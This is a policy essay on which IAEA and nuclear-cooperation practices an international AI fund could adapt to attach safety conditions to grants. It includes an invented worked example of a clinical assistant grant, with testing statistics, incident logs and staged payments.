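Suppose a health ministry has two offers of help with a fever service. The first is worth $10 million, but the donor requires local tests that would cost the ministry $1 million. The second is worth $9.5 million and has no such condition. The ministry takes the second offer because it would keep only $9 million from the first. To win the ministry back, the first donor has to add more than $500,000 or drop the requirement, and dropping it is cheaper.

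Something like this has happened with development loans. Diego Hernandez's *Are "New" Donors Challenging World Bank Conditionality?* (2017) found that, between 1980 and 2013, the World Bank attached about 15 per cent fewer conditions to its loans to African countries for each percentage-point rise in Chinese aid. Those conditions mostly concerned economic policy, and some governments and economists thought they did more harm than good. The finding matters for an AI fund because it shows that a large donor will give way to a competitor.

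Nuclear suppliers did the same. In 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil reactors along with enrichment and reprocessing technology, which the United States had refused to supply because it can also produce material for bombs. France also planned to sell Pakistan a reprocessing plant.

Competition between donors does less damage to conditions that the recipient wants anyway. If a health ministry thinks that an untested service might kill children and end the minister's career, it may prefer the donor who brings a laboratory. The G-77 and China show a similar preference in the nuclear case. The bloc calls the Agency's 1979 rules for screening and running projects, which include the safety standards, "sufficient and effective". But it insists that nuclear security (guarding material against theft and sabotage) must not become a condition of technical cooperation. Its members accept the older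 safety rules because these protect their own patients, but they associate the security condition with other countries' fears. An AI fund could expect the same resistance if it asked a health ministry to test for dangers that mainly worry the US government.

Donors can also agree not to compete by offering looser safety conditions. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the main suppliers began meeting in London, and in 1978 they published common rules for exports. France cancelled the plant for Pakistan that year, under heavy American pressure. The German sale to Brazil went ahead, although Brazil never received most of what it had ordered. The shared rules helped, but they came too late for the German sale and depended on a powerful government's backing.

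AI donors could agree on such terms through the coordination platform that Guterres's report proposes alongside the Fund. The platform would be for everyone who pays for AI capacity, and would have a quarterly forum and a "charter of common principles for AI financing". Guterres intends it to reduce duplication and wasted effort and doesn't mention safety there, but the charter could include a few minimum terms, such as a test in the users' language before a public service opens and a duty to report serious harm. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) likewise proposes a common framework for evaluating frontier models alongside one for capacity and access.

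The hard part is getting the right donors to sign. Since 1978, rich exporting countries have limited the subsidies on their export loans under an arrangement that China has never joined, and Chinese lenders have won business by offering terms the others could not match. An AI charter without China or the United States could be undercut in the same way. American officials might see it as global governance, and Chinese officials might see it as interference. The charter would still be worth having without them. If the European Union, the development banks, the Emirati programme and the large foundations all required the same test, a ministry that wanted to avoid it would have fewer other funders to turn to. The nuclear suppliers never let recipients help write the terms, but an AI charter should, because an outside donor would find it harder to undercut a rule that health ministries had asked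 for.

A single donor can also protect a condition by paying the cost of meeting it. In the example, if the first donor pays the laboratory directly, the ministry keeps the full $10 million and has no financial reason to prefer the offer without tests. This works only when the burden is financial. If the tests would also delay the project, a minister who has already announced the opening date may still choose the donor who can start sooner.

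## Which parts of the IAEA's practice would still work for AI?

A donor that pays for tests still has to decide what the ministry must promise, who will check, and what to do if the tests never happen. The IAEA has dealt with these questions since the 1950s, and an AI fund could copy some of its answers without adopting the rest. Eight parts of the Agency's practice are relevant, and each relies on at least one thing that AI may lack: a government that supplies the technology, a scarce material, slow change, an agreed measure of danger, or a political bargain.

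### Conditions and standards

The Agency can delay a delivery to a hospital until the hospital meets its safety condition. This works only for goods that are hard to get elsewhere, so it would have little effect for a model that anyone can download.

The wording of the Agency's condition would still be useful because it covers the whole assisted operation. An AI fund could likewise attach its condition to a clinic's advice service, whichever model the clinic runs. The IAEA's *Revised Guiding Principles and General Operating Rules* (1979) also cover all assistance "irrespective of the source of the funds or gifts involved". With the same rule, an AI company couldn't donate computing credits through the fund on looser terms than other donors.

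The IAEA sets stricter conditions on some projects than on others. Its safeguards apply to technical assistance only in four sensitive fields (enriching uranium, reprocessing spent fuel, making heavy water and handling plutonium), and only if the help makes a "substantial contribution". Published information and ordinary training courses are exempt. An AI fund could use the same method for safety, although the IAEA's rules are about weapons. Projects involving medical advice, decisions about welfare payments or control of the water supply would carry the full conditions, while a coding course would carry almost none. The fund should not copy the exemption for published information, because an open-weight model can recommend the wrong dose even though it is published.

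The 1979 rules also let the Agency's head approve changes to a project if its nature and main objective stay the same. Under a similar rule, a ministry could replace its AI model without a new application. Safety conditions also transfer, with changes. The main change is that the fund has to withhold later payments, whereas the Agency would withhold a radioactive source.

Shared standards would need more adjustment for AI. An IAEA (2024) overview describes how Agency staff and experts draft a standard, committees and member states review it, and the Agency's head or its Board endorses it. A country that adopts the finished standard saves years of work. But a numerical limit requires an agreed way to measure the quantity it limits, and this many rounds of review make sense only if the technology changes slowly.

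The IAEA's most general standard, *Fundamental safety principles* (2006), contains no dose limits and has stood for twenty years. The World Health Organization and other bodies co-sponsored it, and it covers matters such as who is responsible for safety, what a regulator needs and how to prepare for emergencies. Governments could agree on similar principles for AI now and set numerical limits only for narrow services that laboratories can already measure. If the World Health Organization co-sponsored the AI principles too, health ministries would be less likely to face two conflicting sets of rules.

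The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* describes voluntary standards as a powerful starting point for trustworthy AI, but warns that market forces alone may not be enough. A fund could add some pressure by requiring the services it pays for to meet the standards.

### Registering services instead of models

Under the voluntary code on radioactive sources, each state should keep a register of at least the most dangerous ones. The regulator records what each source is, who holds it and where, and the IAEA offers free software for keeping the register. If a source goes missing, searchers can use the register to learn what they are looking for, and they may find it with a radiation detector.

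This practice relies on a scarce material that can be in only one place at a time. It would not work for AI models, because a register of downloads would be incomplete as soon as someone copied a model's files.

A government can, however, list the AI services that its own offices run. The Dutch government has published such a register since 2022. Each entry could give the responsible office, the model and its version, the languages, and the date of the last test. When researchers find a serious flaw in a model, the health ministry could look up which clinics use it. The register would also help a government use the emergency switch that Mia Mottley wants.

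Such a list depends on officials to fill it in honestly. No detector will find an unregistered chatbot in a district office, but an auditor may find an invoice if the office paid for the chatbot.

### Regulators who review one another

Since 2006 the Agency has organised peer reviews of national regulators. A government that invites a review first assesses itself. Senior regulators from other countries then visit for about two weeks, compare its laws and practice with the safety standards, and recommend improvements. A team usually returns a few years later to see what has changed.

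Peer review needs agreed standards and a regulator to review, but it doesn't need scarce material or a supplier government. Few countries have a single AI regulator. Typically the medicines authority, the data protection office and the telecoms regulator each have part of the job, so reviewers would have to visit all of them.

The IAEA's practice of peer review would transfer fairly well to AI with some changes. Reviewers could ask whether anyone has the power to order a ministry to stop using an AI service, whether anyone has ever done so, and whether the regulator's office employs someone who can read a test report. They couldn't yet judge every test that a regulator relies on, because the methods for testing AI agents are unsettled.

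A fund would be wise to pay for reviews but not cut a grant because of a bad one. If it did cut grants, governments would invite lenient reviewers, or none. The fund could require only that the review take place and that the government publish it. The Agency leaves publication to the country.

### Training and shared laboratories

Under the Agency's fellowship programme, people from one country train in another and then return to their jobs. The 1979 rules let the Agency's head approve fellowships without waiting for the Board's yearly decision on equipment and experts. The programme depends mainly on the field changing slowly enough for the training to stay useful. It would work for AI with little change if the courses taught methods instead of one company's product and fellows took a short refresher every year or so.

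Some fellows could train in Africa instead of Europe or America. IDRC, Canada's development research agency, works with partners in a network of AI research and training laboratories across Africa. Vukosi Marivate, who spoke at Bridgetown, leads one for African languages. A tester from Malawi might learn more there than at an institute that mostly tests frontier models in English.

Regional pooling is the easiest part of the Agency's practice to copy. Asian and Pacific states made the first regional agreement on nuclear cooperation with the Agency's support in 1972, and groups of states in Latin America, Africa and the Arab part of Asia followed. Members share training centres and laboratories that each would struggle to keep busy alone. Pooling relies on neighbours having similar needs and enough trust to depend on one another, and moving from nuclear technology to AI doesn't change either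 condition.

As an invented example, suppose a team of testers can complete eight full tests a year and Barbados needs one. Barbados would pay eight times as much per test for its own team as for its part of a shared Caribbean team.

The AI counterpart already exists, at least on paper. It is called the Global Network for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building (translated from the Spanish in ABC Color's *Guterres advierte del aumento en "riesgos" de la IA*, 2026). It was launched in Geneva in July 2026, and Fudan University in Shanghai took part in the ceremony, according to Black Engineer's *Global AI Governance Takes Center Stage*. A centre that teaches coding may not be able to test a clinical service, so a fund should check what each of the network's 27 centres can do before sending it work.

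The network might also group some of its work by language. More people speak Setswana in South Africa than in Botswana, and people use Kiswahili daily in Kenya, Tanzania and several neighbouring countries. Doctors in two countries that share a language could write and mark one set of questions together. Each country would then check only what differs, such as its treatment guidelines.

The shared pools of chips proposed at Bridgetown would be easier to organise than a shared nuclear laboratory in one respect, because people can use chips in another country over the internet. But patients' records might then cross a border, and the host government could in principle switch off its neighbours' services. Members would have to agree in writing how to handle both risks before they bought anything.

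### What governments agreed after Chernobyl

On 28 April 1986, workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden found radioactive contamination that had come from Chernobyl, where a reactor had exploded two days earlier. The Soviet government announced the accident only that evening. Governments negotiated two conventions over the summer, and the IAEA's General Conference adopted both in September.

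The Convention on Early Notification covers accidents that may send enough radioactive material across a border to matter for another country's safety. The state where the accident happened must tell the countries that may be affected, either directly or through the Agency, and give details such as the time, place and likely cause. Under the Convention on Assistance, a state can ask for help through the Agency or directly from other states. The Agency keeps a list of experts and equipment that governments are prepared to send. It sent specialists to Thailand, for example, after the Samut Prakan accident.

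Notification relies on a political bargain, which governments struck quickly because Chernobyl had frightened all of them. It also helps that other countries can detect a release even if nobody reports it. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of ruthenium-106 that no government had reported, despite the convention. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, although Russia denied responsibility.

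An AI incident may leave its victim with much less evidence than a nuclear accident would. When an AI agent breaks into a database, the only clear evidence of which model did it may be in the developer's records, so the company may know before any government does. A notification treaty for AI would therefore need companies to report to their governments, and those governments to warn the affected states.

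Some laws already address the first step. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but neither law requires anyone to warn a country such as Barbados.

Governments would also have to agree on what to report. Guterres asked at Bridgetown for more openness about serious incidents and near misses, but a near miss is hard to define when nobody can measure AI's dangers well. Compulsory notification does not transfer yet, but a fund could still require the ministries it supports to report serious harm from the services it pays for, without needing a treaty.

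### Six countries, not six teams

Emergency assistance could start sooner, although the countries that most need it often have no national team to receive it. Head Topics reports that the UN envoy Gill cited 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones, but in the World Development Report these figures measure something slightly different.

The World Bank counts more than 500 computer security incident response teams in high-income countries, but says that only six low-income countries have a team that belongs to the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association. The second figure is a number of countries, not teams, and it excludes countries whose teams haven't joined FIRST. Both figures are about computer security in general, not AI, and are older than the report, which takes them from de Salins and Collett (2024),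 in *Digital First Responders*.

The two numbers may not be comparable either. SecurityBrief US's *FIRST marks record growth in global cyber defence* (2026) reports that FIRST's members include teams at companies such as Google, Airbus and Samsung. If the 500 teams are FIRST members too, many of them protect only their own company.

Even so, roughly three-quarters of the about 25 low-income countries have no team in FIRST. Biometric Update's *World Bank experts urge more investment in DPI security resilience* similarly estimates that only 20 per cent of low-income countries have a fully functional team.

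Besides responding to emergencies, a national team has duties in prevention and education, according to *Strengthening National CSIRT Cooperation* (2025) from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. The paper also notes that teams often gain international recognition by joining networks such as FIRST. Aid can help create such teams. The World Bank's *Trust by Design* (2026) lists new national teams in Bhutan, Bangladesh, Sierra Leone and the Kyrgyz Republic among its results.

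Progress has been steady but slow. In 2017 FIRST had 385 members in 82 countries, and its chairman, Thomas Schreck, hoped to have a team in every country within ten years (CyberScoop, *Nonprofit FIRST aims at global coverage for cyber incident responders*, 2017). By January 2026 it had more than 820 members, but in only a little over 110 countries. Schreck also saw trust as a problem because many teams belong to governments that are adversaries. The Agency has the same difficulty with nuclear accidents, but a country can accept doctors for radiation burns without showing them the weak points in its networks.

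An AI fund could pay for national teams and keep a list of experts who will help at short notice, often online. It would also need money it could release quickly. The Agency's 1979 rules set aside up to 2.5 per cent of a year's assistance for requests that arrive after the Board has approved the programme, with a limit of $25,000 each. If the Fund spent $3 billion over four years, the same share would be about $19 million a year. The limit per request should be higher, because $25,000 in 1979 is equivalent to more than $100,000 today.

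Computer security teams are the wrong people to handle some AI incidents. If a chatbot tells a nurse to give a child too much medicine, there has been no security breach. More than 150 countries already share reports of bad reactions to medicines through a World Health Organization programme, and a health ministry could add AI advice to its existing reporting form.

### Servers, batteries and internet links

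The Agency agrees on a specification with the recipient, buys the equipment and has it delivered. This relies on willing sellers and on technology that changes slowly enough for the equipment to still be worth having when it arrives. It doesn't rely much on supplier governments, because most of the equipment is sold on the open market.

The IAEA's practice of supplying equipment would work for AI with some changes. A fund can hand over servers but not a hosted model, and it needs to order the servers late in the project. Under the 1979 rules, if nobody has committed a project's money within two years, the Agency's head may cancel the project and use the money for another approved project in the same country. Two years is too long to leave an order for chips open.

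The World Bank found that governments in developing countries see skills and connectivity as the main obstacles to using AI in front-line services. A battery and a reliable internet link might therefore do more for a rural clinic than a faster processor.

The table lists the two conventions separately because they give different results.

| Part of the Agency's practice | What it relies on most | What has to change for AI | Does it transfer? |
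|---|---|---|---|
| Safety conditions in agreements | Goods that are hard to get elsewhere | The fund holds back later payments | With changes |
| Shared standards | Slow change and, for limits, a settled measure | Principles now, numbers only for narrow services | With changes |
| Registers of radiation sources | A scarce material in one place | Governments list their own AI services | Not for models |
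| Peer review of regulators | Agreed standards and a regulator | Reviewers visit several offices | With changes |
| Fellowships and training | Slow change | Courses teach methods, with refreshers | Almost as it stands |
| Regional pooling | Similar needs and trust | Countries also group by language | As it stands |
| Notification of accidents | A political bargain and releases that others can detect | Companies report first, then governments | Not yet |
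| Emergency assistance | Experts abroad and a local team to work with | Many countries need a team first | With changes |
| Supply of equipment | Willing sellers and slow change | The fund buys late and by function | With changes |

The IAEA practices that transfer best to AI are those that recipients want for themselves, such as training and shared laboratories. Registers and notification are harder to transfer because they depend on people disclosing things they could hide. Private ownership of AI matters less for these practices than it does for access to frontier models. Among them, it affects notification most, because a company may be the only one that knows what happened.

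### An invented grant for forty clinics

The following grant and its figures are invented. A health ministry receives $2 million over three years to run an open-weight clinical assistant in 40 rural clinics. Nurses describe a child's symptoms in Setswana or English, and the assistant suggests what to check and when to send the child to hospital. The model runs on the ministry's own servers.

| What the money pays for | Amount |
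|---|---|
| Servers, batteries and internet links | $500,000 |
| Technical staff | $500,000 |
| Local data and adapting the model | $350,000 |
| Training for nurses | $250,000 |
| One full test and a reserve for six repeats | $210,000 |
| A small safety office | $190,000 |

The grant agreement contains five safety conditions:

1. The ministry names an office that is responsible for the assistant's safety, with a head and a deputy.
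2. Before launch, two doctors mark the assistant's answers to 1,000 randomly chosen questions in each language. The service may open in a language only if no more than four of those answers are dangerous.
3. Clinics record every serious mistake and near miss, and send the record to the office within three days.
4. The office repeats the test after any change to the model, its instructions, the treatment guidelines, the connected tools or the group of users.
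5. The head of the office can suspend the service without asking the minister, and clinics then return to the printed guidelines.

The test uses 1,000 questions because a smaller one would fail too many good services. If the test had 300 questions and allowed no dangerous answers, a service that gives a dangerous answer 3 times in 1,000 would fail about 59 per cent of the time (1 − 0.997³⁰⁰). With 1,000 questions and up to four dangerous answers allowed, that service passes about 82 per cent of the time, while one that gives a dangerous answer 1 time in 100 passes about 3 per cent of the time. At two minutes an answer, each doctor spends about 33 hours on each language.

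The ministry must report every attempt at the test, including failures. A bad service with a 3 per cent chance of passing each attempt would have about a 26 per cent chance of passing at least once in ten attempts with fresh questions.

A regional laboratory checks compliance for the Fund. It can verify some of the conditions better than others.

| Condition | What the laboratory can check | What may escape it | What happens on breach |
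|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible office | The appointment letters, the budget and whether someone answers | Whether the minister listens | No first payment, or no new clinics if the post falls vacant |
| Test before launch | The sample, the doctors' marks and a second marking of some answers | Very rare mistakes | No money for the launch |
| Incident log | Whether it matches a sample of stored conversations | Mistakes that left no trace there | No new clinics until the log is honest |
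| Retest after a change | Whether the files on the servers are the ones it tested | Changes in how nurses use the advice | Clinics go back to the last tested version |
| Power to suspend | A yearly drill in which the office stops the service for a day | Whether the office would dare to use it in a real case | No new clinics until a drill succeeds |

An incident log is hard to check because it may be short either because the service is good or because the clinic is hiding mistakes. Estimating how many mistakes to expect helps a little. If each of the 40 clinics asks ten questions a day, and 3 answers in 1,000 are dangerous, the assistant will give about 36 dangerous answers in 30 days. Nurses will catch many of them and miss others, but a log with no entries for a month would be hard to believe. The Fund must never cut a payment because a clinic reports a lot of mistakes, or clinics will stop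 reporting them.

Checking whether the model has changed is easier. The laboratory runs a standard program that turns the model's files into a short code, and does the same for the instructions and guidelines. Even a tiny change to a file gives a different code. The check covers only the server that the laboratory examines, and a contractor may be running something else on another machine.

The Fund pays in four parts: $700,000 once the office exists, $500,000 after the test for the first ten clinics, $600,000 for the other thirty after six months of honestly kept logs, and $200,000 at the end, once the ministry has written the five conditions into its own regulations.

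Suppose a contractor installs a newer model in month 12 and nobody tests it. The laboratory finds that the code has changed, and the safety office tells the clinics to go back to the old version. They can do this the same day, because the ministry still has a copy of it. If the ministry refuses, the Fund withholds the $600,000 due in month 14 but keeps paying the doctors and the safety office, because stopping their pay would make an untested service more dangerous.

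In month 30, the same breach would put only $200,000 at risk. After month 36, the Fund has nothing left to withhold and can't switch off the ministry's servers, so enforcing the conditions depends on the national regulations. The ministry should also keep a safe copy of the old model and not count on a free successor, because the World Bank finds that the share of notable new models that are open has fallen steadily since 2020.

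### Who should carry the burden?

This grant puts five duties on the ministry and none on the company that developed the model. Critics could fairly say that a poor country has to prove its clinics are safe while a rich supplier has no obligations. Guterres made the related point in Bridgetown that the countries most exposed to AI's risks should have a say in decisions about it, according to ABC Color.

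Nuclear safety has a similar imbalance, in that the Agency's principles put the main responsibility on whoever operates a facility, such as a hospital. But a manufacturer of radiotherapy machines has to satisfy medical regulators in the countries where it sells, whereas a developer that publishes an AI model for free may have no such duty when a clinic abroad uses it.

The Fund can at least pay for the duties it imposes. In the example, it pays the whole $400,000 for testing and the safety office, so the burden on the ministry is mostly time and political inconvenience. It should also not impose duties the ministry can't reasonably perform, such as testing whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon. Only the developer and a few specialised institutes can do that properly.

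The Fund could pay contractors and hosting companies only if they agree by contract to disclose known flaws, give notice of changes and help investigate serious incidents. It can't make the developer of an open-weight model sign a contract, but it can prefer models whose developers publish their safety tests. That preference puts little burden on the ministry if several models would do the job.

Developers also need duties under public law. The Norwegian-Finnish appeal calls for them, but Diario de Pernambuco's *Grupo de países quer criar um órgão de supervisão global da IA* (2026) noted that even Britain, France and Italy were missing from the original signatories. Until such duties exist, the objection remains partly right. But waiting for them wouldn't protect the clinic's patients, who could be harmed by a mistake in Setswana that the developer's own tests never covered.

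McNeil thinks the UN treats the spread of AI as inevitable and asks only how countries can take part in it. A safety test has little point if the ministry must deploy the assistant whatever the result, so the grant should let the ministry reject it. If the assistant fails the test and nobody can fix it, the ministry should be able to spend the remaining money on more nurses or better printed guidelines.

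### Ten more clinics

The ministry could instead spend the $400,000 for safety on ten more clinics, since the other $1.6 million pays for 40 clinics at $40,000 each. Some governments would prefer the extra clinics. Organisations and individuals sent more than 1,500 written submissions before the UN's first dialogue on AI governance in July 2026. Governments were the only group that put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026).

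Whether ten more clinics are worth having depends on how likely the untested assistant is to be bad. Let *q* be that chance. Count the benefit of a good assistant as 1 per clinic and the harm of a bad one as *h* per clinic. Fifty clinics with an untested assistant are then worth 50(1 − *q*) − 50*qh* on average. Forty clinics with a tested one are worth 40(1 − *q*), if the test catches every bad assistant and the ministry cancels it. Testing is the better choice when

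*qh* > 0.2(1 − *q*).

If a bad assistant does as much harm as a good one does good (*h* = 1), testing is the better choice when *q* is more than one in six. If it does twice as much harm, testing is the better choice when *q* is more than one in eleven. This assumes a perfect test and ignores the children who go without a good assistant while the doctors mark answers. It also ignores the money a ministry saves by cancelling a bad assistant before buying equipment for all 40 clinics.

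Nobody knows what *q* is for most medical AI. The World Bank found that only 0.2 per cent of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care. It concluded that researchers have evaluated few AI health projects well enough to justify using them on a large scale. A ministry with good evidence from a similar country could reasonably run a shorter test and open more clinics.

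Much of the money spent on safety also supports access. The questions and marked answers help engineers improve the assistant in Setswana, and nurses may be more willing to use a service that local doctors have checked. In a statement published by the United Nations, Gill makes a similar point about AI in general: "the benefits land where institutions, skills and data already exist."

The objection is strongest for small projects. A project with a $100,000 grant can't afford a $60,000 test, and a tool that helps clerks find old files doesn't need one. For small medical projects, the regional laboratories could spread the cost. If five ministries shared a $60,000 test in Kiswahili, each would pay $12,000 plus the cost of checking its own guidelines.

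If a fund spends most of its safety money on foreign consultants and conferences, it has less to spend on access and patients are no safer. The doctors who mark the answers and the people who run the safety office should mostly be local, and the fund should publish what share of the safety money reaches them.
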